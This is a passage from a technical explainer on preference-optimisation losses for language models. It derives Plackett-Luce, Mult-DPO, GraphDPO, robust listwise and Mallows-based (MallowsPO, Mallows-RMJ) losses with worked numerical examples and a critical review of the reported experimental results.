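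If a fraction $q_i$ of people choose response $i$, the average push on that response is $q_i-p_i$, which is zero when the model's share $p_i$ equals the observed one. The best gap between two responses is therefore the log of the ratio of their observed shares, which is the counterpart of DPO's logit rule. For responses A, B and C with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the best gap is 0.51 between A and B and 0.41 between B and C. The loss also shares DPO's weaknesses, in that the best gap is infinite when everyone agrees and likelihood displacement can occur.

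### Rankings as successive choices

The race also produces rankings, if one writes down the order in which the clocks ring. Exponential waiting times have no memory. Once the first clock has rung, the time left on each of the others has the same distribution as at the start. Second place therefore goes to the winner of a new multinomial logit choice among the remaining responses, with the same rewards. This is the Plackett-Luce model, and for a top-$k$ ranking it gives

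$$P(y_1\succ\dots\succ y_k\mid S)=\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{y\in S\setminus\{y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}\}}e^{r(x,y)}}.$$

The corresponding loss is the sum of $k$ best-of-set losses, each on a smaller choice set than the one before. For the ranking A, B, C, choosing A first adds 0.680 to the loss and choosing B over C adds 0.474, for a total of 1.154. This ranking has a probability of 0.315, the highest of the six possible rankings. The reverse ranking has a probability of 0.070 and a loss of 2.654.

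Including the second choice can change whether training pushes a response up or down. When the record includes only that A is best, training pushes B down by 0.307. If B is also ranked second, the second choice adds an upward push of 0.378, for a net rise of 0.070. Both choices push C down, by 0.564 in total.

The probabilities of the three rankings in which A comes before C add up to 73.1%, the same as the Bradley-Terry probability. The two models agree on every pair in this way, but the pairs within one ranking are not independent. This matters for rank breaking, which splits rankings into pairs before training.

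Medical statisticians use the same formula for survival times. In Cox's proportional-hazards model, the *hazard* is the rate of death among patients who are still alive. It equals a shared baseline multiplied by the exponential of the patient's own risk score. When someone dies, the chance that it was a given patient is the exponential of that patient's score divided by the sum of the exponentials for everyone still at risk. The product of these chances over all deaths is Cox's partial likelihood. Nagpal (2025), in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, points out that it is identical to the Plackett-Luce likelihood. The first choice corresponds to the earliest death, so a high utility means a short time, as in the race above.

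The baseline hazard in Cox's model cancels just as $Z(x)$ does, even if it varies over time, so all the clocks in the race can speed up or slow down together without changing the probability of any ranking. But the ratio between any two clocks' rates must stay constant. Nagpal expects this assumption to fail for content that some people love and others hate, and warns that Plackett-Luce models will then misjudge preferences. Nagpal's argument is theoretical and includes no experiment to show how large the error would be.

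### Earlier names for the loss

Researchers had used versions of this loss on language models before Tang and Feng derived it from a choice model. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model this way in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They asked people to pick the best of four responses, reasoning that a person who has already read and understood the prompt can judge extra responses with little extra effort. They presented the loss as softmax classification, without reference to economics.

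The DPO paper included a Plackett-Luce loss in an appendix in 2023, but its sentiment experiment used a pairwise loss instead, training on all six pairs of the four responses to each prompt. A later method, Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO), applied a Plackett-Luce loss to ordered lists of responses.

Softmax-DPO, from 2024, trains recommender systems on one item that a user liked and several others. As Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mult-DPO*, its loss is what Plackett-Luce gives when only a single winner is recorded, so it is the same as the best-of-set loss. InfoNCA, also from 2024, uses numerical scores instead of choices. It converts the scores into target shares with a softmax and trains the policy's shares to match them. When one response has the entire target share, this loss is also the best-of-set loss.

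### Several good responses in no particular order

People often approve of several options without ranking them. A reader may like four books on a list and ignore the rest. The record then implies only that the reader prefers each of these four to each of the rest.

If a record shows which items were liked but not their order, Plackett-Luce can handle it exactly by adding up the probabilities of all the orders in which the liked items could have come first. Ten liked items can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. Rearranging the sum reduces it to about a thousand terms, but the number still doubles with each extra liked item.

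Mult-DPO replaces the ranking with a simpler event. Imagine drawing $k$ items from the softmax shares, putting each one back before the next draw, where $k$ is the number of liked items. The method maximises the probability that these draws produce every liked item exactly once:

$$P_{\mathrm{Mult}}=k!\prod_{i\in\text{liked}}p_i.$$

Suppose someone approves of A and B but not C. The exact Plackett-Luce probability is 0.540, the sum over the rankings A, B, C and B, A, C. Mult-DPO's probability is $2\times0.506\times0.307=0.311$. It is lower because some draws pick the same item twice, which no record can match. Zhu and colleagues prove that it never exceeds the exact value, so the Mult-DPO loss is an upper bound on the exact loss. They also prove that the exact probability is at most $(1+L/R)^{k-1}$ times Mult-DPO's, where $L$ and $R$ are the sums of $e^{r}$ over the liked and the remaining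 items. This second bound loosens as the liked items' scores rise relative to the rest, which is the aim of training, and tightens when the remaining items include high-scoring ones.

The substitution also changes the training target. Mult-DPO's loss is lowest when the liked items share the probability equally, so it does constrain their relative rewards. A already has slightly more than half the total, so the loss pushes it down a little even though the person approved of it. The exact likelihood would push A up.

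Zhu and colleagues tested the method on book, film and conversational recommendation, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. They measured NDCG@5, a score between 0 and 1 that rewards putting relevant items near the top of the first five. With the larger model, the scores were:

| Method | Goodreads (books) | MovieLens (films) | Reddit (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.087 | 0.056 | 0.092 |
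| Softmax-DPO | 0.118 | 0.063 | 0.104 |
| Sum of all liked-versus-other pairs | 0.125 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| Mult-DPO | 0.129 | 0.075 | 0.137 |

Standard errors are between 0.002 and 0.0035, so the lead over summed pairs is convincing on Reddit but could be noise on Goodreads. BigRec, which only imitates good recommendations, scored 0.0747 on films against Mult-DPO's 0.0751, and was slightly ahead with the smaller model.

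It is not yet known whether the approximation reduces accuracy. Zhu and colleagues could compute the exact loss only for records with at most three liked items, and there were too few of these records to compare the trained models usefully. An extension to several preference levels takes each level in turn as the liked set and compares it with everything below it. Using four levels of film preference instead of two raised the small model's score from 0.065 to 0.073.

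### Ties and partial orders

Automatic tests of a model's answers often produce ties. Eight attempts at a maths problem may contain five correct and three wrong answers, and any order within those groups would be arbitrary. A full Plackett-Luce ranking still requires an order within each group, so the gradient would push apart the scores of equally good answers.

GraphDPO, which Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) present in *Beyond Pairs*, draws an arrow from each response to every response it beats and leaves ties unconnected. Every response with at least one outgoing arrow then gets its own multinomial logit choice, against all the responses it beats:

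$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{e^{\hat r_i}}{e^{\hat r_i}+\sum_{j\,\text{beaten by}\,i}e^{\hat r_j}}.$$

The loss for a prompt is the average of these terms. With two responses there is one preference, and the loss is the DPO loss. For a strict ranking, each response is compared with itself and every response below it, which gives the Plackett-Luce loss, except that the terms are averaged. When responses fall into ordered groups, all responses in a group are compared with the same lower-ranked responses. Computing the sums from the bottom group upwards keeps the amount of computation proportional to the number of responses.

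With ties, the terms no longer multiply to a proper probability. If A and B are tied above C, for example, GraphDPO uses two choices, A over C and B over C, with probabilities 0.731 and 0.622. Their product is 0.455, but the exact probability that C comes last is 0.540. The product treats the two comparisons as independent, but both involve C, and both results are more likely when C's utility happens to be low. The same calculation gives 0.235 for B coming last and 0.102 for A. One of the three must come last, so the probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to only 0.79. Liu and colleagues accordingly describe GraphDPO as a surrogate for a likelihood. It still rewards the right order within every connected pair.

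The two approximations push the responses in this record quite differently. The table shows the push on each response in units of $\beta$. GraphDPO's values are those before averaging, which halves them.

| Method | Probability of the record | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Plackett-Luce | 0.540 | +0.19 | +0.33 | −0.52 |
| Mult-DPO | 0.311 | −0.01 | +0.39 | −0.37 |
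| GraphDPO | 0.455 | +0.27 | +0.38 | −0.65 |

Liu and colleagues trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on eight attempts per problem, sampled during training. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GraphDPO scored 92.4%, compared with 88.8% for PRO and 87.1% for DPO trained on the best and worst attempts. On the harder MATH-500, GraphDPO scored 87.4%, while both other methods scored between 82% and 83%. On APPS, a programming benchmark, it scored 72.9%, about four points above PRO and every other baseline. Adding a verified solution as the top response raised GraphDPO's three scores by 0.3 to 1.5 points.

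These results support the treatment of ties more than the use of graphs. On the two maths benchmarks an answer is either right or wrong, so there are only two groups, and GraphDPO amounts to softmax-DPO repeated for each correct answer. More than two groups occurred only on APPS, where programs can pass some of the tests. The untrained model's attempts formed three or more groups on 17.8% of APPS prompts. Gains over that model were larger on prompts with more groups, although such prompts may leave more room for improvement. Programs that passed the same number of tests counted as tied even if they passed different ones, so the experiments included no partial order more general than ordered groups. They also included no human judgements.

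### Rankings that may be wrong

In other datasets every response has a place in the ranking, but some of the places are mistaken. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, train against a worst case. They suppose that an adversary can move up to a fraction $\rho$ of the probability from the recorded ranking to any other ranking of the same responses. The loss becomes

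$$(1-\rho)\,\ell(\text{recorded ranking})+\rho\,\max_{\sigma}\ell(\sigma),$$

where $\ell$ is the Plackett-Luce loss and $\sigma$ runs over all possible rankings.

Sorting the responses from lowest to highest reward gives the worst ranking. The Plackett-Luce loss is minus the sum of the rewards, which is the same for every order, plus the sum, over the stages, of the logarithm of the total $e^{r}$ of the responses not yet ranked. Those totals stay highest when the responses with the lowest rewards are ranked first. In the example, the worst ranking is C, B, A. With $\rho=0.05$, the loss on the ranking A, B, C rises from 1.154 to $0.95\times1.154+0.05\times2.654=1.229$.

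The extra term limits the policy's confidence. For a pair on which all the records agree, the best margin is now finite, and it equals $\log 19$, or 2.94, when $\rho$ is 0.05. The term does not discount labels that look suspicious. If the recorded ranking is the exact reverse of the policy's own, it is already the worst case, so the loss is the same as without the term. Any protection against errors has to come from keeping the rewards closer together.

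Wu and colleagues also prove that the robust loss is convex for a fixed dataset, so a standard method finds the global optimum. The proof assumes a log-linear policy, in which the log-odds between responses are linear in the parameters, and neural language models are not log-linear.

Their experiments corrupted the training rankings of UltraFeedback, a dataset with four responses per prompt. One corruption swapped the two adjacent responses with the closest scores, and the other moved a lower-ranked response into first place. The next table gives Kendall's $\tau$ for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on uncorrupted test rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

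| Corrupted training rankings | DPO | Plackett-Luce | Robust, $\rho=0.05$ | Robust, $\rho=0.10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| 40%, close neighbours | 0.291 | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| All, close neighbours | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| 40%, wrong first place | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| All, wrong first place | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

With $\rho=0.05$, the correction helped in every corrupted condition and hurt slightly on clean data. The gain was sizeable only when every training ranking had the wrong winner, and even then the robust model was barely better than chance. With $\rho=0.10$, the results were worse than ordinary Plackett-Luce in every condition. A 0.6-billion-parameter model showed much the same pattern, except that $\rho=0.10$ was marginally better than ordinary Plackett-Luce in one corrupted condition.

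In a second experiment, the policy wrote new responses during training and a reward model ranked them. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's answers with the preferred responses in the dataset. Without the correction, the larger model won 25.0% of comparisons after training on two responses per prompt and 23.8% after training on four. With $\rho=0.05$, it won 27.7% and 28.9%. The correction thus accounted for more of the improvement than the longer lists did. The smaller model's win rate was highest at $\rho=0.02$, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that developers have to tune this value.

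## What does a Mallows model assume, and how was it first used for pairs?

The Plackett-Luce model builds a ranking out of rewards. Mallows models, which the statistician Colin Mallows introduced in 1957, start instead from the consensus order, the *central ranking* $\mu_0$. The probability that a person holds the ranking $\mu$ is

$$P(\mu)=\frac{\phi^{\,d(\mu,\mu_0)}}{\sum_{\mu'}\phi^{\,d(\mu',\mu_0)}},$$

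where $d$ is a distance between rankings and the sum runs over every possible ranking. Each extra unit of distance multiplies the probability by the *dispersion parameter* $\phi$, a number between 0 and 1. When $\phi$ is close to 0, almost everyone holds the central ranking. When it is 1, all rankings are equally common.

### Two distances

Mallows worked with two distances between rankings. Kendall's tau counts the pairs of responses whose order differs between the two rankings. Spearman's rho sums the squared differences between each response's positions in the two rankings. (Both names also refer to correlation coefficients, such as the Kendall's $\tau$ in the results on corrupted rankings.) The table shows both distances for the central ranking A, B, C and $\phi=0.5$.

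| Ranking | Kendall distance | Probability | Spearman distance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0.381 | 0 | 0.651 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0.190 | 2 | 0.163 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0.190 | 2 | 0.163 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 0.095 | 6 | 0.010 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 0.095 | 6 | 0.010 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 0.048 | 8 | 0.003 |

Spearman distances grow faster than Kendall distances, so the same $\phi$ describes a population that agrees much more. Which ranking is closer to the centre can also depend on the distance used. *MallowsPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which brought these models into preference optimisation, gives an example with four responses and the central ranking A, B, C, D. The rankings B, A, D, C and A, C, D, B both reverse two pairs, but their Spearman distances are 4 and 6. With $\phi=0.5$, the first is therefore four times as probable as the second under Spearman's rho, but the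 two are equally probable under Kendall's tau.

The meaning of $\phi$ also depends on the length of the list. Under Kendall's tau with $\phi=0.5$, people reverse an average of 30% of the pairs in a list of three responses but only 16% in a list of ten. A value estimated from short lists would therefore be wrong for long ones.

### Why choice probabilities are hard to compute

Most preference records contain a choice, not a complete ranking. The probability of choosing a response from a choice set is the total probability of all the rankings that place it above the other responses in the set. If a person sees only A and C, the rankings that place A above C are A, B, C; A, C, B; and B, A, C. Under Kendall's tau, their probabilities add up to 0.762. B affects this probability even though the person never saw it. Without B, A and C would be adjacent in the central ranking, and the probability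 would be 0.667.

With $n$ responses there are $n!$ rankings. Under Kendall's tau, the denominator of the Mallows formula simplifies to the product $1\times(1+\phi)\times(1+\phi+\phi^2)\times\cdots$, with $n$ factors, which is 2.625 in the example. The sum over compatible rankings is harder to compute because responses outside the choice set can fall anywhere in the order. Feng and Tang (2022) report in *On A Mallows-type Model For (Ranked) Choices* that the best method for single choices under Kendall's tau needs a fast Fourier transform and on the order of $n^2\log n$ steps. For a language model, $n$ is the number of responses it could write. Feng and Tang instead replace Kendall's tau with a distance called the reverse major index, which gives simple formulas for choice sets of any size.

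Pairs are an exception because Mallows found a formula for pairwise probabilities under Kendall's tau in 1957. This made pairwise records the natural place to start.

### Ranks as rewards

A Mallows loss also needs the central ranking, and finding the one that best fits a dataset is a hard search problem. Chen and colleagues avoid the search by treating the negative of a response's rank as its reward, so the best response has reward −1, the next −2, and so on. The rest of the derivation is the same as for DPO, and the margin between two responses becomes the number of places between them in the ranking. The loss computes this number from the policy, so no one has to specify the ranking.

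The substitution loses part of what distinguishes a Mallows model. Differences in rank are whole numbers, but a policy's margins need not be. In the running example, the implicit rewards 1, 0.5 and 0 put A half a place above B and one place above C, although C is two places below A in the ranking. If A's reward rises to 3, the loss treats A as two and a half places above B and predicts more wins for it. A true Mallows model would leave the prediction unchanged because the order is the same.

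Taking ranks literally also gives absurd values. If 97 other possible responses lie between A and B, the gap is 98 places, and with $\beta=0.1$ the policy would have to raise the odds of A against B by a factor of $e^{980}$. It makes more sense to read the margins as positions on a continuous scale only loosely related to rank.

### The theta loss

MallowsPO has two versions, named theta and phi after the two models that Mallows studied. Theta uses Spearman's rho and phi uses Kendall's tau. Both contain the dispersion parameter $\phi$, which may differ between prompts.

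For the theta version, Chen and colleagues take the probability that a response beats another one $s$ places below it to be

$$\sigma\big(-2s\log\phi(x)\big)=\frac{1}{1+\phi(x)^{2s}}.$$

Putting DPO's margin $m$ in place of $s$ gives the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\theta}=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(c(x)\,m\big),\qquad c(x)=-2\log\phi(x).$$

This is DPO with an extra factor inside the logistic function. DPO itself corresponds to $c(x)=1$, or $\phi=0.61$, for every prompt.

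The formula does not give the pairwise probabilities of the Spearman model. With $\phi=0.5$, it gives 0.8 for neighbours, such as A over B, and 0.941 for responses two places apart, such as A over C. Adding up the probabilities of the matching rankings in the table gives 0.824 for A over B and 0.977 for A over C.

The difference comes from how the ranking model is derived. Suppose a person makes all three comparisons independently, choosing A over B with probability 0.8, B over C with probability 0.8, and A over C with probability 0.941. In 7.5% of cases the results form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Discarding those cases gives exactly the Spearman model, in which the ranking A, B, C has probability $0.8\times0.8\times0.941/0.925=0.651$. The theta formula therefore applies to each comparison before the cycles are discarded, and the model's own pairwise probabilities apply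 afterwards.

The argument works for any number of responses. In the product of the probabilities of a ranking's pairwise results, the denominators are the same for every ranking, and the response in position $i$ contributes its numerator once for each of the $n-i$ responses below it. Collecting the exponents gives the sum of squared displacements. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the discrepancy by calling the pairwise probabilities "inconsistent".

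This may not matter much for training on pairs. Someone who compares only two responses to a prompt cannot produce a cycle, so the unconditioned formula reasonably describes the recorded comparison. But the formula is then a Bradley-Terry model with evenly spaced rewards and a different scale for each prompt. The loss does not use the Spearman distance, and good results from training with it would not be evidence that human rankings follow a Mallows distribution.

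### What the extra factor does

The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) explains $c(x)$ as a weight that is lower for prompts on which people disagree, to prevent overfitting, and higher for prompts on which they agree, to strengthen the alignment effect.

This describes early training accurately. All margins start at zero, where the push on a pair is $c/2$, so a prompt with $c=1.2$ gets 1.5 times the push of one with $c=0.8$. As the margin grows, the push becomes $c\,(1-\sigma(cm))$, which fades sooner when $c$ is large. The two prompts get equal pushes at a margin of about 1.3. At a margin of 3, the prompt with $c=0.8$, which has more disagreement, gets twice the push of the other.

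The weighting explanation fails more clearly at the optimum. Suppose that $\phi$ is 0.5 for one prompt and 0.25 for another, and that people compare two neighbours in the central ranking for each prompt. The theta formula predicts majorities of 80% and 94%. DPO would fit them with margins of 1.39 and 2.77, but the theta loss fits both with a margin of 1. The policy therefore moves equally far on both prompts, even though people agree more on the second. One of Chen and colleagues' own propositions supports this. It shows that the theta loss is equivalent to DPO with the KL penalty multiplied by $c(x)$, so more agreement means a stronger pull towards the reference policy.

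Nor does any positive $c$ remove DPO's infinite best margin on unanimous records.

### The phi loss and its jump at zero

The phi version uses Mallows's 1957 result for Kendall's tau. A response beats one that is $s$ places below it with probability

$$g(s)=\frac{s+1}{1-\phi^{s+1}}-\frac{s}{1-\phi^{s}}\quad\text{for } s>0,\qquad g(-s)=1-g(s).$$

With $\phi=0.5$, this gives 0.667 for a gap of one place and 0.762 for a gap of two, which matches adding up the probabilities of the rankings in the table. Unlike the theta formula, it is the pairwise probability under the Mallows model. The loss is $-\mathbb{E}\log g(m)$, which uses $g$ in place of DPO's logistic function.

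The trouble is that the formula describes whole places and the margin is continuous. As $s$ shrinks towards zero from above, $g$ approaches

$$\frac{1}{1-\phi}+\frac{1}{\log\phi},$$

which is 0.557 when $\phi=0.5$. From below it approaches 0.443. A tiny change in the margin can therefore move the predicted probability by 11 percentage points, and no positive margin predicts a majority smaller than 55.7%. Two different responses in a ranking are always at least one place apart, so the original model never uses this part of the curve. The jump is wider for smaller $\phi$. At 0.05, the value that Chen and colleagues used in a toy problem with five options, it goes from 0.281 to 0.719.

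Training starts at this point because the policy is initially identical to the reference policy, so every margin is zero and the second fraction in $g$ is 0/0. The jump also does not guide training. With $\phi=0.5$, the loss on a record drops from 0.81 to 0.58 when its margin turns positive, but the gradient on either side does not include this drop.

Chen and colleagues offer two smooth substitutes in an appendix. One is the logistic curve $\sigma(-s\log\phi)$, which equals $g$ at one point and one half at zero. The table compares the curves at $\phi=0.5$.

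| Gap $s$ | Phi formula | Logistic substitute | Theta formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | 0.557 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.613 | 0.586 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.762 | 0.800 | 0.941 |
| 3 | 0.838 | 0.889 | 0.985 |

The logistic substitute is the theta formula with its factor halved. According to the appendix, the two losses then differ only in the value of $\beta$, so the substitute keeps nothing specific to Kendall's tau.

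The other substitute is a cubic polynomial fitted around zero. Chen and colleagues suggest fitting it either between −0.1 and 0.1 or over a range that depends on $\phi$, about −1.4 to 1.4 when $\phi=0.5$. The rest of the phi curve can stay as it is. However, to meet that curve at the edges of the narrower range, the cubic has to rise from 0.43 to 0.57, with an average slope almost three times the steepest slope of the logistic function. Pairs near zero would therefore get unusually large gradients, and all pairs are near zero at the start of training.

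Chen and colleagues do not state which substitute they used in each experiment. This makes their phi results harder to interpret, because with the logistic version any difference from theta would be due to the effective $\beta$.

### Estimating dispersion from next-token entropy

Both losses need a value of $\phi$ for every prompt. The direct way to get one would be to ask many people about the same responses, but most datasets contain too few judgements for that. Chen and colleagues use the language model's own uncertainty instead:

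1. Run the model, as it was before preference training, over both responses. At each position, record the entropy of its distribution over the next token.
2. Average these entropies and divide by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The result, $h$, is 0 if the model is certain of every token and 1 if it considers all tokens equally likely.
3. Take $-\log h$ and multiply it by a constant that makes the average over the dataset equal to 1. This number serves as the factor in the loss.

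For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, an average entropy of 1 gives $-\log h=2.46$, and an average entropy of 2 gives 1.77. If the average of $-\log h$ over the dataset is 2.12, the factors are 1.16 and 0.84. Under the theta formula, these factors give majorities of 76% and 70% between neighbouring responses, so doubling the entropy makes only a modest difference.

Scaling to a mean of 1 saves developers from tuning another constant, but it also fixes the average level of disagreement in advance. The average prompt gets $c=1$, the value in DPO, however much the people whose preferences are in the dataset agree. At best, the estimate can compare prompts within one dataset. Strictly, it compares pairs of responses, since the text of both responses affects the entropy.

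Chen and colleagues computed the factor for two datasets. For IMDB film reviews, almost all the values lay between 0.8 and 1.2, while Anthropic's dialogue data had a wider and more lopsided spread. They present this as evidence that human preferences are dispersed. However, they measured how predictable the text is to the model, so the conclusion about people depends on the estimate being valid.

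### Does uncertainty about wording measure disagreement?

The argument for the estimate rests on two extremes. If $\phi$ is near 0, everyone agrees about every pair, so the next token should be certain. If $\phi$ is 1, either response in a pair is equally likely to be preferred, so all tokens should be equally likely. Neither inference follows from the method's assumptions, because the policy that maximises the MallowsPO objective depends on the reference policy, the central ranking and $\beta$, but not on $\phi$. So people could agree more or less about the same central ranking without changing the entropy of this policy.

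A better justification would be that models learn from human writing. Where people write many different answers, the model is uncertain, and people who would write different answers may also prefer different ones. The examples in *MallowsPO* partly fit this idea. Estimated dispersion is low for questions about the capital of Kentucky or the site of the battle of Waterloo, and high for a request for ocean activities.

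Other examples in the same lists fit less well. One high-dispersion prompt asks for three bullet points on teaching a child to set the dinner table. Such an answer can be worded in many ways, but judges might easily agree that one set of instructions is clearer. The low-dispersion list includes a conversation that ends with the user thanking the assistant, presumably because polite replies are predictable. A yes-or-no question about a divisive issue could produce the opposite error, because the answers vary little in wording but judges may disagree a great deal about them.

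Chen and colleagues checked the estimate on simulated data. They drew rankings from a Kendall model with known dispersion, recorded the top item as the winner and the bottom item as the loser, and computed the entropy of the winners and losers. The estimate followed the true value of $-\log\phi$. This supports the claim that the entropy of people's choices reflects how much they disagree, although that claim is close to true by definition. The simulation involved no language model, so it could not test whether entropy over tokens also reflects disagreement.

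Even in this favourable setting, the estimate may not be proportional to the true value of $-\log\phi$. With three responses, the unscaled estimate is 0.14 when the true value is 0.69, and 1.13 when it is 2.30. The larger true value gets the larger estimate, but no single scaling constant can correct both.

Later evidence on the quality of trained models comes from *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024), whose team overlaps with that of *MallowsPO*. Adding the entropy factor to DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 0.16 points, averaged over two judges and two ways of scoring. With GPT-4 as judge, the win rate fell slightly. The factor looked more useful when added last to a recipe with length normalisation and a modified reference policy. There it raised the length-controlled win rate from 48.5% to 51.7% with GPT-4 as judge, with standard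 errors of about 0.8, but by only 0.6 points with Llama 3 70B as judge. Even a reliable gain would not show that the factor measures disagreement, since scaling the loss by the model's confidence could help for other reasons.

Tang and Feng extend the estimate to larger choice sets by averaging the entropy over all the responses. The only validation they mention is the original simulation. The estimate could be tested directly by collecting many judgements on each of many pairs and checking whether the judges split more evenly where the entropy is higher. Chen and colleagues leave open how the factor improves performance and how to estimate dispersion more accurately.

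## How does the reverse major index make Mallows usable for larger choice sets?

The Mallows-RMJ ranking model replaces Kendall's tau with the reverse major index (RMJ) of Feng and Tang, so responses outside the choice set no longer affect the choice.

### How the index measures distance

Start at the top of a ranking and compare each response with the one directly below it. Whenever the central ranking has the two the other way round, add the number of responses that come after the upper one. For a ranking $\mu$ that lists $y_1,\dots,y_n$ from best to worst, the index is

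$$d(\mu,\mu_0)=\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(n-i)\;\mathbb{I}\{\mu_0\text{ places }y_{i+1}\text{ above }y_i\},$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. In a list of ten, a reversal in the first two places adds 9 and a reversal in the last two adds 1.

Kendall's tau also counts reversed pairs that are not neighbours. If the central ranking is A, B, C, D and a person ranks the responses D, B, A, C, four pairs are reversed, so the Kendall distance is 4. The two reversals between neighbours are D above B, which adds 3, and B above A, which adds 2, so the RMJ is 5.

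With three responses and $\phi=0.5$, the model looks like this:

| Ranking | RMJ | Weight $\phi^{d}$ | Probability | Probability under Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 0.381 | 0.381 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.190 | 0.190 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 0.25 | 0.095 | 0.190 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.190 | 0.095 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 0.25 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 0.125 | 0.048 | 0.048 |

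The weights add up to 2.625 under both distances, and the only difference is that B, A, C and B, C, A have swapped weights. RMJ is therefore hard to defend as a measure of how far apart two opinions are. It treats B, C, A as closer to the consensus than B, A, C, even though the first ranking moves the consensus favourite to the bottom and the second only swaps the top two.

The index is not symmetric either. The ranking B, C, A is at distance 1 from the central ranking A, B, C, but if B, C, A were the central ranking, A, B, C would be at distance 2. Feng and Tang acknowledge the asymmetry and note that Kendall's tau is the only measure that satisfies a longer list of axioms from 1959. They argue that disagreements near the top matter more for human preferences, and that RMJ, unlike Kendall's tau, reflects this.

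### Choice probabilities without the other responses

The rankings that start with A have a total weight of 1.5, those that start with B 0.75, and those that start with C 0.375. Dividing by 2.625 gives choice probabilities of 0.571, 0.286 and 0.143, each half the one before. Feng and Tang prove that the same pattern holds in every choice set:

$$P(y\mid S)=\frac{\phi^{\,k(y,S)}}{1+\phi+\dots+\phi^{|S|-1}},$$

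where $k(y,S)$ is the number of responses in $S$ that the central ranking places above $y$. Only a response's rank within the set matters.

For a pair, the formula gives the better response a probability of $1/(1+\phi)$, or 0.667 in the example. A has this probability against C as well as against B and, unlike under Kendall's tau, its probability against C doesn't depend on whether B exists. Pairwise Mallows-RMJ therefore works like a model in which everyone shares one order and reports each pair the wrong way round with the same probability, $\phi/(1+\phi)$.

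The simple formula depends on an odd feature of the model. After a person places a response, the candidates for the next place form a queue. The remaining responses that the central ranking puts below the one just placed come first, followed by the remaining responses above it, with each group in central-ranking order. Each candidate has $\phi$ times the probability of the one before it. After B, the queue is C, A, so a person who ranks B first puts C second with probability 0.667 and A second with probability 0.333. With five responses A to E, a person who ranks C first is four times as likely to put D second as A.

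When B is ranked first, C is more likely than A to come second. This is a strange description of how people rank options, but the formula requires it. A person shown only A and C picks A if their full ranking has A first, which has probability 0.571, or B first and A second, which has probability $0.286\times0.333=0.095$. The sum is 0.667. If A were more likely than C to follow B, the sum would be larger, and the probability of picking A over C would depend on whether B existed, as it does under Kendall's tau. Any ranking model that gives these probabilities for both pairs and triples must also make C more likely than A to follow B.

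The oddity does not appear in records that name only the best response. It does affect the probability of a top-$k$ ranking $y_1,\dots,y_k$, which is

$$P(y_1\succ\dots\succ y_k\mid S)=\phi^{\,d}\,\frac{\psi(|S|-k)}{\psi(|S|)},\qquad \psi(n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1+\phi+\dots+\phi^{i-1}\big).$$

The exponent $d$ is the sum over neighbours in the RMJ definition, restricted to the $k$ listed responses and with $|S|$ in place of $n$, plus the number of unlisted responses that the central ranking places above $y_k$. If a person picks A and then B from the three responses, $d$ is 0 and the probability is $1/2.625=0.381$. For B and then C, $d$ is 1, because the person left out A, and the probability is 0.190. For B and then A, $d$ is 2 and the probability is 0.095.

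### Losses that count misordered pairs

Taking the negative logarithm turns the exponent into a count multiplied by $w(x)=-\log\phi(x)$, which is 0.693 when $\phi(x)=0.5$. Tang and Feng borrow from MallowsPO both the entropy estimate of dispersion and the use of ranks as rewards. The choice probabilities here depend only on the order of the rewards, so the policy's rewards need not be whole numbers.

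For a pair, the exact loss is $w(x)$ if the policy gives the rejected response the higher implicit reward, and zero otherwise. For a best-of-set record it is

$$w(x)\sum_{y\in S\setminus\{y_w\}}\mathbb{I}\{\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)<\hat r_\theta(x,y)\},$$

which is $w(x)$ times the number of responses that the policy ranks above the chosen one. A top-$k$ record gives a weighted count of the same kind. These losses leave out the logarithm of the denominator. That term depends on $\phi$ and the size of the choice set, but not on the policy. In the running example the loss is 0 if someone chooses A, 0.693 for B and 1.386 for C.

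Feng and Tang minimise the same count when they fit their model to consumer choices, using integer programming to search over central rankings. Their estimate converges to the true ranking as long as every pair of items keeps appearing together in choice sets. Nobody can run such a search over all the responses a language model could write, so training has to change the order indirectly, by adjusting the network's parameters. This requires a gradient, which the count doesn't provide because it stays constant until two responses swap places and then jumps.

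Tang and Feng therefore replace the indicator $\mathbb{I}\{z<0\}$ with the smooth curve $\sigma(-z)$, where $z$ is a difference in implicit reward. Writing $\hat r_i$ for the implicit reward of $y_i$, the losses that they use in training are:

| Record | Smoothed Mallows-RMJ loss |
|---|---|
| Pair | $w\,\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)$ |
| Best of set | $w\sum_{i\ne w}\sigma(\hat r_i-\hat r_w)$ |
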